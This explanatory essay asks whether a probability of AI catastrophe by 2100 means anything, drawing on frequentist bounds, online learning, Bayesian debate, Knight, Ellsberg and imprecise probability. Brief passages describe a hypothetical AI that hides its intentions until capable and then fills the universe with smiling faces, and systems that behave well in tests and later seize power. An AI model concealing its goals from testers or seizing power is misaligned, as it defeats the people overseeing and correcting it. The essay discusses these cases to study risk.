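If a model gets 10% of 4,600 test examples wrong, the researcher can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 8% and 12%. As with Neyman's intervals, the 95% is how often the procedure would produce a range containing the true rate if it were repeated with fresh test sets. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works inside. With 500 examples the margin is about 6 points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 examples.

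The bound applies to one model that the researcher picked without looking at the test set. Making it hold for 1,000 such models at once takes about 13,200 examples, less than three times as many as for one model. But if the researcher uses each score to design the next model, the later models depend on the test set and this calculation no longer applies. Students who follow Murray and Onken's advice avoid this mistake.

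### When the future differs from the test set

The blog post *train test split* (2025) discusses an experiment by Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, and several colleagues. To check whether years of reuse had made ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, unreliable, they built a new test set by the original procedure and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the 0.6-point margin that Hoeffding's bound gives for a single model on ImageNet's 50,000 original test images. Models that had done better on the old photographs still generally did better on the new ones. Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to the new photographs being slightly harder by accident, rather than to reuse of the test set, which is the mistake that courses warn about.

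More test data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model misreads 2% of X-rays from new machines and 30% of those from old machines. In a hospital where old machines take 5% of the X-rays, its error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

In a second hospital, where those machines take half the images, the error rate is 16%. Testing on a million images from the first hospital would only give a more precise estimate of the 3.4% error rate there. If a third hospital uses a kind of machine that was missing from the test, its error rate could be anything up to 100%.

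People's reactions to a model can also change the data it receives. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) lists such feedback loops, adversaries and shifting distributions as threats to the validity of forecasts. All three could affect advanced AI, which would change the world around it and might face people trying to misuse it.

Someone with this training has good reason to ask which test set supports a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100. But the same question applies to anyone who thinks the chance is 0.01% because AI systems have been safe so far. Neither the rule of three nor Hoeffding's bound offers a guarantee for systems more capable than the ones people have tested.

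### Guarantees without a fixed distribution

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that doesn't assume the future resembles the past. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used horse races to explain it to LessWrong readers in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). Someone who knows nothing about horses bets on a series of races. Before placing each bet, they hear tips from N advisers, and after each race they see which horse won. Their regret is their total loss minus that of the adviser who turns out to have done best over the whole series.

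One method starts by giving every adviser the same weight. Before each race, the bettor picks an adviser at random, with a probability proportional to weight, and follows their tip. Afterwards they multiply each adviser's weight by exp(−η × that adviser's loss), so bad tips cost influence. If every loss is between 0 and 1 and the bettor chooses η well, their expected average regret over T races is at most

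√(ln N / (2T)).

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this comes to √(20.7 / 20,000), or about 0.03 per race. η is about 0.13, so an adviser loses roughly 12% of their weight for each completely wrong tip. An adviser whose total loss is 161 units lower than anyone else's will outweigh all the others combined. The guarantee holds for any series of results, even if someone fixes the races to hurt the bettor, as long as they can't predict the bettor's random choices.

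The guarantee is only relative, however. If all the advisers are useless, the bettor will do about as badly as the best of them. Adding an adviser for every possible series of yes-or-no predictions doesn't help. Over T rounds there are 2ᵀ such series, so the bound stays at √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59, however large T is, and someone tossing a coin would do better. Somebody has to choose which advisers to include, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

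The method also needs repeated rounds with feedback. With a billion advisers, the bound on average regret tells us nothing for the first ten rounds, because it is above 1 and average regret can never exceed 1. AI catastrophe by 2100 provides only one round. We could make it one of 10,000 questions about AI and weight the advisers by their record on the others, but the guarantee would still allow a total regret of about 320. A forecaster could be completely wrong on the catastrophe question and add less than 1% of that amount.

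This method matches Bayes' theorem when each adviser states a probability, their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and η is 1. The bettor then multiplies each adviser's weight by that probability and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two advisers start with equal weight, one says 80% for rain and the other says 40%, and it rains, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. A Bayesian who started with two equally likely hypotheses that gave those probabilities would get the same numbers. The Bayesian would call them credences, but the online learner can rely on the method's guarantee without believing any of the advisers.

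### Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

Steinhardt once thought that everything should have a Bayesian explanation, and wrote the essay for readers who still did. Steinhardt replies to the Dutch book argument by saying that he would rather match reality than be internally consistent. If a trader's program is about to earn thousands of dollars, making the trader first check that no subset of its trades loses money would waste time.

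Steinhardt also discusses the complete class theorem, roughly the result that for any non-Bayesian decision rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every possible world. The theorem doesn't identify that rule, and many Bayesian rules are terrible. For example, someone who starts out certain that AI is harmless and ignores all evidence to the contrary is following a Bayesian rule.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Bayesianism is "a coherent background epistemology which underlies everything" and was never supposed to be a toolbox of algorithms. He expected that whenever a frequentist method works, there is a Bayesian explanation of why. He added that neural networks are useful too, but that doesn't make them a good theory of knowledge. He said he would reconsider if someone both refuted the Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem and similar results, and produced an alternative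 that survived the same scrutiny.

Yudkowsky then challenged Steinhardt with the example of an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. So far it has done this by making people happy, but once it is capable enough, it hides its intentions and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky doubted that any guarantee based on the AI's past behaviour could prevent this. He suggested an AI that is uncertain about its goals and asks its programmers when it finds more than one interpretation.

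Steinhardt sketched an online learner that could also consult its programmers for a small fixed penalty, such as 0.001. He thought any AI about as intelligent as a person would cope with changes of context, but another commenter replied that people often cope badly with such changes. Steinhardt's stronger point was that someone who makes no assumptions can't rule out that moving a speck of dust will blow up the universe. A Bayesian avoids this worry only by giving that possibility a low prior.

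The smiling-faces example shows what a guarantee based on test data lacks, but a Bayesian isn't much better placed to say how likely the disaster is. A friendly AI and a smile-maximising AI would both have produced the same happy people up to now, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at the prior. Yudkowsky's background theory lets someone state a probability where Hoeffding's bound gives none, but it doesn't supply the evidence for that probability.

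### Bayesian machine learning

Machine learning has a long Bayesian tradition. Ordinary training produces a single setting of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian instead starts with a prior over possible settings, updates it on the data, and averages the settings' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose two settings fit the training data equally well, but one gives a new patient a 10% chance of illness and the other gives 50%. If the two settings were also equally probable under the prior, the average is 30%, and the disagreement is a sign that the patient may be unlike those in the data.

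David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this approach for neural networks in the 1990s. Ordinary training can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms. Many researchers penalise large weights, which gives the same answer as finding the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero.

The main obstacle to using Bayesian methods in machine learning is computation, because nobody can average over every setting of a network with billions of weights. In the 2023 dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, the defender of frequentism said that Bayesian methods need far more computation than mainstream ones and give no better results. The other participant, though more sympathetic to Bayesianism, had the same impression. In 2025 and 2026, developers of the largest language models still trained one setting of the weights to minimise average loss. Bayesian methods remain useful when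 data are scarce or each trial is expensive, such as when researchers choose the settings for their next experiment.

This only partly vindicates frequentists. The defender of frequentism admitted that classical theory had failed to predict deep learning's success, because it implied that such large networks would memorise their training data and do badly on anything new. A commenter added that trying many algorithms and keeping what works is too generic to count as frequentism.

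The participants also disagreed about what the success of mainstream methods means for safety. The one more sympathetic to Bayesianism feared that machine learning researchers were on course to build something that would kill everyone, partly because they don't understand how their algorithms behave in new situations. Trying things and seeing what works isn't enough if a system might behave well during tests and then seize power. In that case, researchers need a theory that rules out such systems, or a way to inspect their internals.

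The two participants finally agreed that frequentism has the advantage of describing algorithms people can run, while Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited. They wanted a new theory that would describe real algorithms and also guide people towards good ones. This differs greatly from Yudkowsky's position in 2014, but neither participant concluded that AI catastrophe has no probability, and the one who feared AI killing everyone was the one who thought Bayesian machine learning didn't work.

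### Recht on the limits of optimisation

Recht has since criticised the wider influence of mathematical decision-making in *The Irrational Decision* (2026), which traces how mathematicians who designed early computers in the 1940s came to define rationality in a way that makes every decision a statistical problem. The mathematician Bultheel (2026), reviewing the book, lists four things that made this idea practical: optimisation, game theory, large randomised experiments and statistical prediction.

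Kun (2026), another reviewer, summarises Recht's conditions for using this kind of rationality. Success must have an unambiguous definition, be measurable and stay the same over time. It must be possible to state the problem as one of optimisation, and those affected must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough. Recht thinks other decisions should rest on moral values and on expertise that nobody has formalised.

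These conditions rule out deciding how fast to develop AI by multiplying a 10% chance of catastrophe by the number of lives at stake, because people disagree about what would count as success and their values may change. Someone could accept this and still report a credence of 10%, since the objection is only to making the decision by calculation.

Kun largely agrees with Recht but complains that the book doesn't explain what the other ways of knowing are. Kun also notes that Recht's targets include Pinker, who himself scorns high estimates of extinction risk. So people who dislike such estimates can have quite different views about mathematical rationality.

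In *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, a 2026 blog post prompted by the book, Kyunghyun Cho recalls spending years minimising average loss as a machine learning researcher. Cho began to approach other problems in the same way, looking for something measurable and then optimising it. Serious illness and the pandemic deepened Cho's doubts about this habit. Cho now stresses that an optimal decision is optimal on average, and that people wrongly assume it is right for each individual.

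This is only one person's account, but it supports the idea that training shapes how people think beyond their work. The training made Cho keener to quantify things, but Cho's later doubts came largely from experiences outside it.

### Good scores by bookkeeping

Machine learning theory deals with forecasts of single events, such as rain tomorrow. Roth (2021), in *Calibrated Prediction*, a lecture for an algorithms course, treats each forecast as one round in a long game and judges the forecaster on the whole series. Foster and Hart similarly treat probability as long-run frequency when they define calibration.

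*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that forecasters who make many predictions can score well on many measures by correcting their past errors, without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose they predict a basketball player's free throws, and their score depends on how close their average forecast is to the share of shots that go in. They can start with 0% and then always predict the previous result, saying 100% after a hit and 0% after a miss. Their forecasts then repeat every result except the last, so after T shots their average forecast differs from the share of hits by at most 1/T.

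If the player alternates between hits and misses, this forecaster will be certain and wrong on every shot. Yet after 100 shots, the average forecast is 50%, exactly the player's hit rate.

Calibration is harder to fake, because the forecasts must match the results at every stated percentage and not only on average. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that a forecaster can fake it too with bookkeeping alone. In one simple version, the forecaster keeps a tally for each percentage of whether events have happened more or less often than forecast. At 0% they can't have happened less often, and at 100% they can't have happened more often. So there are always two neighbouring percentages where events have happened at least as often as forecast at the lower one and no more often than forecast at the higher one. The forecaster chooses between them at random, with odds that balance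 the two tallies. Whatever happens next, the errors tend to cancel, and in the long run the forecasts are calibrated to within roughly the gap between neighbouring percentages.

Recht argues in the blog post *Calibrated Games* (2026) that a forecaster who knows the scoring rule in advance will do well at fantasy sports, weather prediction and election forecasting through bookkeeping. Recht cautions that an impressive record in prediction markets may reflect "cooking the books" rather than "clairvoyance".

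How impressed we should be by a forecaster's score depends on what we compare it with. If a player makes 70% of their shots, someone who says 70% every time will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Perdomo and Recht's methods guarantee a score about as good as the best constant forecast, so a bookkeeper can get close to 0.21. If someone else scores 0.10 on the same shots, they probably know something about the shots. A bookkeeper can nearly match that score too, but only if they see the other person's forecast before each shot. As Perdomo and Recht stress, the results are only as good as the baseline, and no algorithm can guarantee that a good baseline exists.

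This weakens part of Alexander's argument from Samotsvety. A calibrated record alone doesn't show that a team understands politics or technology. The record is better evidence if the team was also more accurate than other forecasters who answered the same questions with the same information. Bookkeeping requires feedback between forecasts, so it is unlikely to explain a team's success if the team answered many questions at once and they all resolved a year later.

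A forecaster who makes only one forecast has no past errors to correct. In the free-throw method, the opening forecast is 0% only because the forecaster has to start somewhere, and 100% would have worked just as well. Perdomo and Recht's result therefore gives us no reason to think that a 10% forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 is too high, too low or meaningless.

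## Risk and uncertainty in economics

Frequentists and machine learning researchers ask what data support a 10% chance of AI catastrophe. Some economists would reply that no such data exist, so the future of AI is uncertain rather than risky. Other economists learned as students to give every event a probability, even ones that have never happened. Economists have also developed ways to reason about uncertain events without settling on one number.

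### Knight's three categories

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probability judgements into three categories:

- A priori probabilities, which people can calculate without any trials. The chance of a six on a perfect die is 1/6, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out.
- Statistical probabilities, which people get by counting. Nobody can work out from first principles what share of a city's buildings will burn down, but an insurer can look up how many burned in earlier years.
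- Estimates, for cases that nobody has a valid way of grouping with others. A manufacturer who is deciding whether to expand a factory has to rely on judgement, because too few other decisions are similar enough to count.

Knight used "risk" for probabilities that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for situations in which they can only estimate. He thought the difference was one of degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and we can always group a case with others if we are loose enough about what counts as similar. Someone could count how many past factory extensions succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result. He thought people more often group one person's judgements across many kinds of situation, and trust that person according to how often they have been right. Forecasters do something similar when they check how many of their 17%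 predictions came true.

By this classification, the 10% in the running example is an estimate. Knight accepted that business people make estimates. He insisted that they form an opinion about what will happen, then a second opinion about how far to trust the first. The result is a fraction, so it looks just like a probability, but Knight called it "fatally misleading" to treat the fraction as an objective chance that the judgement is correct.

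Knight wrote that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated case. Measurability matters when people can group many cases so that gains and losses even out. He doubted that a sensible person would treat any decision as completely isolated, except perhaps one that risked their whole fortune or their life. Human extinction is even more isolated, since nobody would survive to average it with later cases. A person can therefore accept Knight's distinction and still act on a 10% credence in AI catastrophe as they would on a one-in-ten lottery.

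### Why uncertainty explains profit

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits, since free competition should push prices down until they only cover costs. A known risk can't explain profit because it is just another cost. Knight gives the example of champagne bottles, a fairly constant share of which burst. Suppose a producer spends $19 on each bottle and 5% burst. A hundred bottles cost $1,900 and 95 survive, so each one sold has cost $20. Every producer can work this out, and competition pushes the price to $20. Fire insurance similarly replaces a building owner's small chance of ruin with a steady premium.

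Entrepreneurs agree on wages and rents before they sell the product, so they have to guess its price. A company that commits to $1 million in costs might take in $1.3 million or $800,000. If everyone knew the probability of each result, companies would bid against each other for workers and materials until the average gain disappeared. Knight concluded that profit exists because nobody can calculate these probabilities, so some people can gain by judging the future better than others or by being luckier.

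This theory allows entrepreneurs to have credences, as long as they can't turn them into a cost that all their competitors would agree on.

### Keynes on the distant future

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. He didn't count roulette as uncertain, and thought life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, when a new invention would become obsolete, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that "we simply do not know" these things and have no scientific basis for calculating any probability of them.

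Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had multiplied each possible benefit and harm by its probability and added up the results. He thought they do this by treating the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, by assuming that current prices already reflect what is to come, and by copying everyone else. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a tiny probability because nothing terrible has happened yet may be relying too much on the present, and someone who says 10% because several famous researchers do may be copying them.

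People had reason to take the danger of war seriously even though they didn't know its probability. Britain was already rearming when Keynes wrote, and the war began two years later.

### Did Knight deny that people have probabilities?

Economists disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that he accepted the modern view that people always act as if they have personal probabilities. They read his "uncertainty" as referring to situations where insurance markets collapse because of moral hazard or adverse selection.

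Moral hazard means that insured people take less care. If an insurer promised to cover all of a factory's losses, the owner would have little reason to run it well. Adverse selection occurs when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Suppose half of all new businesses have a 10% chance of failing and half have a 50% chance, and only the owners know which kind they have. An insurer that covers them all and pays $100 for each failure must charge each owner $30 to break even. Owners of the safer businesses may find that too expensive and leave, and then the insurer has to charge the rest $50.

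Much of the book supports the first part of this interpretation. Knight imagines a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each, and says that if the man has to bet, he must act as if the chances are equal. Knight also says that people act on the degree of confidence they feel, whether or not it comes from an objective probability. The second part fits less well with the chapters that define the terms. There, Knight says people can't measure uncertainty mainly because the situation is too unusual to group with others, which can be true even when everyone is honest and equally well informed.

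In the standard economic model, everyone has precise personal probabilities, and insurers could in theory cover any uncertainty. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia report that the model's supporters cite Lloyd's of London, which insures highly unusual risks. The three also argue that de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory behind the model, made a theoretical case for uncertainty. If that is right, even a subjective Bayesian could accept something like Knight's distinction.

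### Savage's followers and Knight's defenders

Standard economics courses nevertheless teach Savage's theory. Students learn to list the possible outcomes of an act, give each one a probability p and a utility u (a number for how much the person values it), and choose the act with the highest expected utility:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

The calculation is the same whether the probabilities come from a roulette wheel or from somebody's opinion about a new product. An economist with this training has no theoretical reason to refuse to give AI catastrophe a probability.

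Milton Friedman, who succeeded Knight as the leading figure of the Chicago school of economics, said he didn't believe the distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid, because economists can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. Treating investors this way may help an economist predict what they will do, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are well founded.

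The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, defended Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. In a summary of the book, Kay says that much of modern finance and macroeconomics depends on Friedman's assumption. He also accuses LeRoy and Singell of rewriting history to claim that Knight hadn't meant what he clearly said.

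Kay replies to the Dutch book argument that sensible people don't bet on most things. Kay doesn't know or care which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, and no bookmaker can profit from that. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone must have a betting price for everything. But governments can't avoid a decision about AI in the way a person can decline a bet, because doing nothing is also a choice.

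The book had warned that an epidemic caused by a new virus was to be expected. Kay still thinks it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. But we can estimate it roughly. The world had at least four influenza pandemics in the century before Covid, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year, or roughly 0.3% a month. Wuhan has about one person in 700 of the world's population, so if pandemics were equally likely to start with anyone, the probability would be about 0.0005%. That assumption is poor, but a virologist could improve on it, which would be impossible if the question made no sense. AI catastrophe is a better example for Kay, because there are no earlier cases to count.

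Kay recommends that people start with a realistic story of how they expect things to go, look for events that would derail it, and choose plans that would survive them. For example, banks should hold spare capital, and engineers should design systems in which one part can fail without destroying the rest. Central bankers have sometimes expressed similar doubts about measuring risk. The reference article *uncertainty* quotes Alan Greenspan, who said in 2004, as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that policymakers can quantify only a limited number of risks with any confidence.

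### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that no set of probabilities can explain. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
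| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, because they know that a third of the balls are red, while there may be no black balls. Most also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow, while as few as 30 may be red or yellow.

Suppose such a person has a credence b that the ball will be black. Their credence in yellow must then be 2/3 − b. If they prefer bet 1 to bet 2, they must think red more likely than black:

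1/3 > b.

If they prefer bet 4 to bet 3, they must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow":

2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − b), so b > 1/3.

No number is both below and above one third. A dislike of gambling can't explain the choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Anyone who wants the money should pick the bet they think is more likely to win.

These choices violate Savage's P2, under which a consequence that two acts share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both pay $100 on yellow. If we cover up the yellow column, bet 3 looks the same as bet 1, and bet 4 the same as bet 2. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should therefore prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

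Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous, meaning that people have some information but little confidence in any particular probability. He tried his examples on leading theorists of the time. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them but felt guilty about it, and Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Savage also violated them and stood by his choices.

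Not all later experiments have found a strong dislike of ambiguity. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white, and found that this dislike had only a secondary influence on people's choices.

### Who is wrong, the choosers or the axioms?

Raiffa thought the choosers were wrong, and offered an argument to change their minds. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet a person gets. Plan X gives them bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails. Plan Y gives them bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3 should apparently prefer plan X, since it gives them the bet they like better however the coin lands. But the two plans are equally good, because each has a 50% chance of winning $100 whatever is in the urn. If the ball is red, plan X wins on heads and plan Y wins on tails.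 If it is black, plan X wins on tails and plan Y on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails.

Ellsberg replied that the coin had changed the problem. Plan Y combines a bet on black with a bet against black, so the unknown number of black balls no longer matters. A person who dislikes bets 2 and 3 because of that unknown number can consistently have no objection to plan Y. This seems a good answer, but it means giving up the principle that a person who prefers one bet if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails must prefer the plan that combines them.

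Ellsberg also thought the choices were too deliberate to dismiss as mistakes, because people who made them understood the axioms and, after reflection, still didn't want to follow them. Savage had said that his axioms bind only people who accept them on reflection, so by his own standard this was a serious objection. He admitted in a letter that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, but he knew of no equally systematic theory to replace his own.

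People who refuse to give AI catastrophe a probability may be like the people choosing bets in Ellsberg's urn problem. They may know that AI could go badly without being willing to act on any one number. But the urn is a much easier case, because everyone knows that the chance of drawing black is between 0 and 2/3, and nobody has established such a range for AI catastrophe.

### The maxmin rule

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler offered a theory that allows Ellsberg's choices. In their theory, a person has a set of probabilities instead of one, calculates the expected utility of each act under every probability in the set, and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

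For the urn, the set might include every value of b from 0 to 2/3. If we treat dollars as utility, the expected values are:

- Bet 1: $33.33, whatever b is.
- Bet 2: $100 × b, which is lowest when there are no black balls, at $0.
- Bet 3: $100 × (1 − b), which is lowest when there are no yellow balls, at $33.33.
- Bet 4: $66.67, whatever b is.

So the person chooses bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3, as most people do. The two choices no longer conflict, because the worst value of b is 0 for bet 2 and 2/3 for bet 3. Plans X and Y both have a lowest value of $50, so the person is indifferent between them and avoids Raiffa's objection.

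Ellsberg's own rule was less pessimistic than maxmin. It averages an act's lowest expected value with its expected value on the person's best single estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more they trust it. If the best estimate of b is 1/3 and the two values get equal weight, bet 2 is worth $16.67 and bet 3 is worth $50, so the person makes the same choices as under maxmin. Ellsberg thought many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they believe.

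Someone who follows maxmin doesn't have to settle on one probability, but their decision depends on the highest probability of catastrophe they are willing to consider. Suppose a government can spend 5 units on safeguards that would prevent an AI catastrophe costing 100. Someone with a single credence of 3% expects to lose 3 without the safeguards, so they wouldn't buy them. Someone who follows maxmin with a set from 1% to 60% judges doing nothing by the expected loss of 60, so they would buy them. If they rule out no probability, they have to act as if a catastrophe were certain without safeguards.

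But the rule doesn't always favour caution about AI. Suppose the safeguards might themselves lead to a different disaster, also with a loss of 100, and that its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The worst expected loss from buying the safeguards is then 85, including their cost, so the same person would do nothing.

Even some economists who sympathise with Ellsberg doubt that theories of this kind show his choices to be rational. Klaus Nehring argues that a rational person should aim for robust choices rather than try to avoid ambiguity. What counts as robust depends on the context, so Nehring thinks people may reasonably break the usual rules of consistent choice.

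### Ranges of credence

Maxmin is one way to make decisions with imprecise probability, which represents someone's beliefs by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. In the discussion of Dutch books, a ticket pays $100 if AI catastrophe happens, and one person would buy it for at most $5 and sell it for at least $20. That person's credences run from 5% to 20%.

A range of probabilities can express a difference that a single number leaves out. Alexander gives heads a 50% chance whether a coin is fair or has an unknown bias. Someone using ranges would still give heads exactly 50% for the fair coin, but might give it a range of 0 to 100% for the other.

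A person who holds a set of probabilities learns from evidence by updating each one with Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone's credence in AI catastrophe runs from 1% to 60%, and they read reports of deceptive AI systems that they consider 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The lower end rises to 10% and the upper end to about 94%, so the whole range is higher but also wider.

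Someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 100% faces a worse problem. Bayes' theorem can't move a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Excluding those two values doesn't help, because the set still contains priors so close to them that any given piece of evidence hardly moves them. A person who claims such total ignorance about AI can never learn anything about it. To learn, they have to rule out some probabilities at the start, which takes judgement, just as choosing a single prior does.

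It is also unclear where a range should end. Someone who can't say whether their credence is 10% or 12% may find it just as hard to say whether their range stops at 20% or 22%. Even with rough limits, the range may describe their opinion better than a single number, just as "between 30 and 50 people" can describe a crowd better than "41".

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that credences should be sharp, meaning single numbers. Suppose someone's credence in a hypothesis H runs from 10% to 80%. They know that they will get two offers, one straight after the other:

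- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If the probability of H is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has one of 25p − 10. A person with a single credence has reason to refuse bet A only if p is at least 60%, and bet B only if p is at most 40%, so they never have reason to refuse both. For the person with the range, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Neither bet is clearly worth taking, so it seems reasonable to refuse each one. Elga concluded that no good rule for choosing with imprecise credences avoids this problem.

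A defender of ranges can reply that the person should plan ahead. Suppose the person follows maxmin and has already taken bet A. Refusing bet B would leave them with a bet whose worst expected value is −$5, while accepting it would give them a certain gain of $5, so they will accept it. Because they can foresee this, they should take bet A in the first place rather than judge it as if bet B weren't coming.

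This reply fails if bet B comes as a surprise. The person may then refuse both bets and miss a certain $5, which someone with a single credence would never do. They don't lose money, though, as the victim of a Dutch book does. Similarly, a government that can't settle on a probability might reject an investment that pays off only if AI goes well, and later reject a safeguard that pays off only if AI goes badly, even though the two together would have left it better off in either case.

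Some people who work on AI safety have adopted imprecise probability. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel and introduced it in 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site closely linked to LessWrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go badly wrong if the truth isn't among its hypotheses, and no real agent can hold a complete model of a world larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be a set of probability distributions. For example, it might specify every second digit in a stream of data and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. This is a theory of how an AI system could reason, not advice on stating catastrophe probabilities, but it shows that some people close to the rationalist community don't think ideal reasoning requires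 a single number.

### Certainty for, certainty against and ignorance

Lohn (2026) applies a related idea to AI catastrophe in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn thinks a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance, and proposes splitting an expert's opinion into three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I).

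Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. They don't know what is on the other three. Since they know of one star, one blank pair and three unknown sides, their three numbers are

[C, N, I] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn calls C the Belief in a star, which is 1/6 here. The Plausibility of a star is C + I, or 4/6, because four sides could have one. For the probability, Lohn ignores the unknown sides and takes the share of stars among the known ones:

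C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

Two experts can therefore state the same probability of AI catastrophe and mean very different things. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to have no ignorance and gives a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence either way, but their probability is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003), which is also 25%. The Plausibility of a catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

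Experts can also agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn discusses a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much they don't know. For example, both might assign 0.0005 to the evidence for a catastrophe, with the sceptics assigning 0.4995 to the evidence against it and 0.5 to what they don't know, and the concerned group assigning 0.0015 and 0.998. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility.

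The probability depends heavily on the formula used to turn the three numbers into one. With the die, Lohn's formula assumes that the unseen sides have the same share of stars as the seen ones. If we instead give each unseen side a 50% chance of a star, the probability is 1/6 + 3/12, or about 42%. The same change would raise the ignorant expert's probability of catastrophe from 25% to almost 50%. Lohn's formula also gives 100% for someone with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], and no answer for someone who is completely ignorant. So it is doubtful that an expert who says 25% has numbers like [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] in mind.

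Combining experts raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one independent expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, nothing in the two opinions conflicts, and the combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32.

If two experts give catastrophe weights of 0.15 and 0.20 and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The same 15% and 20% can therefore lead to very different results, depending on what the experts meant and which rule an analyst prefers.

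With a die, we know there are six sides and three are hidden. Nobody knows how many facts about AI are still hidden, so an expert who reports 0.7 for ignorance is making another estimate in Knight's sense. Lohn admits that the new numbers, like probabilities, are "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and that it won't. Experts who dislike numbers could answer the two extra questions in words.

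## Two arguments against putting a number on AI catastrophe

Lohn thinks policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability of AI catastrophe, as long as they also ask how much evidence supports it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard these estimates. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects well enough to estimate the probability. Neither argument assumes that one-off events lack probabilities.

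### What a government would have to justify

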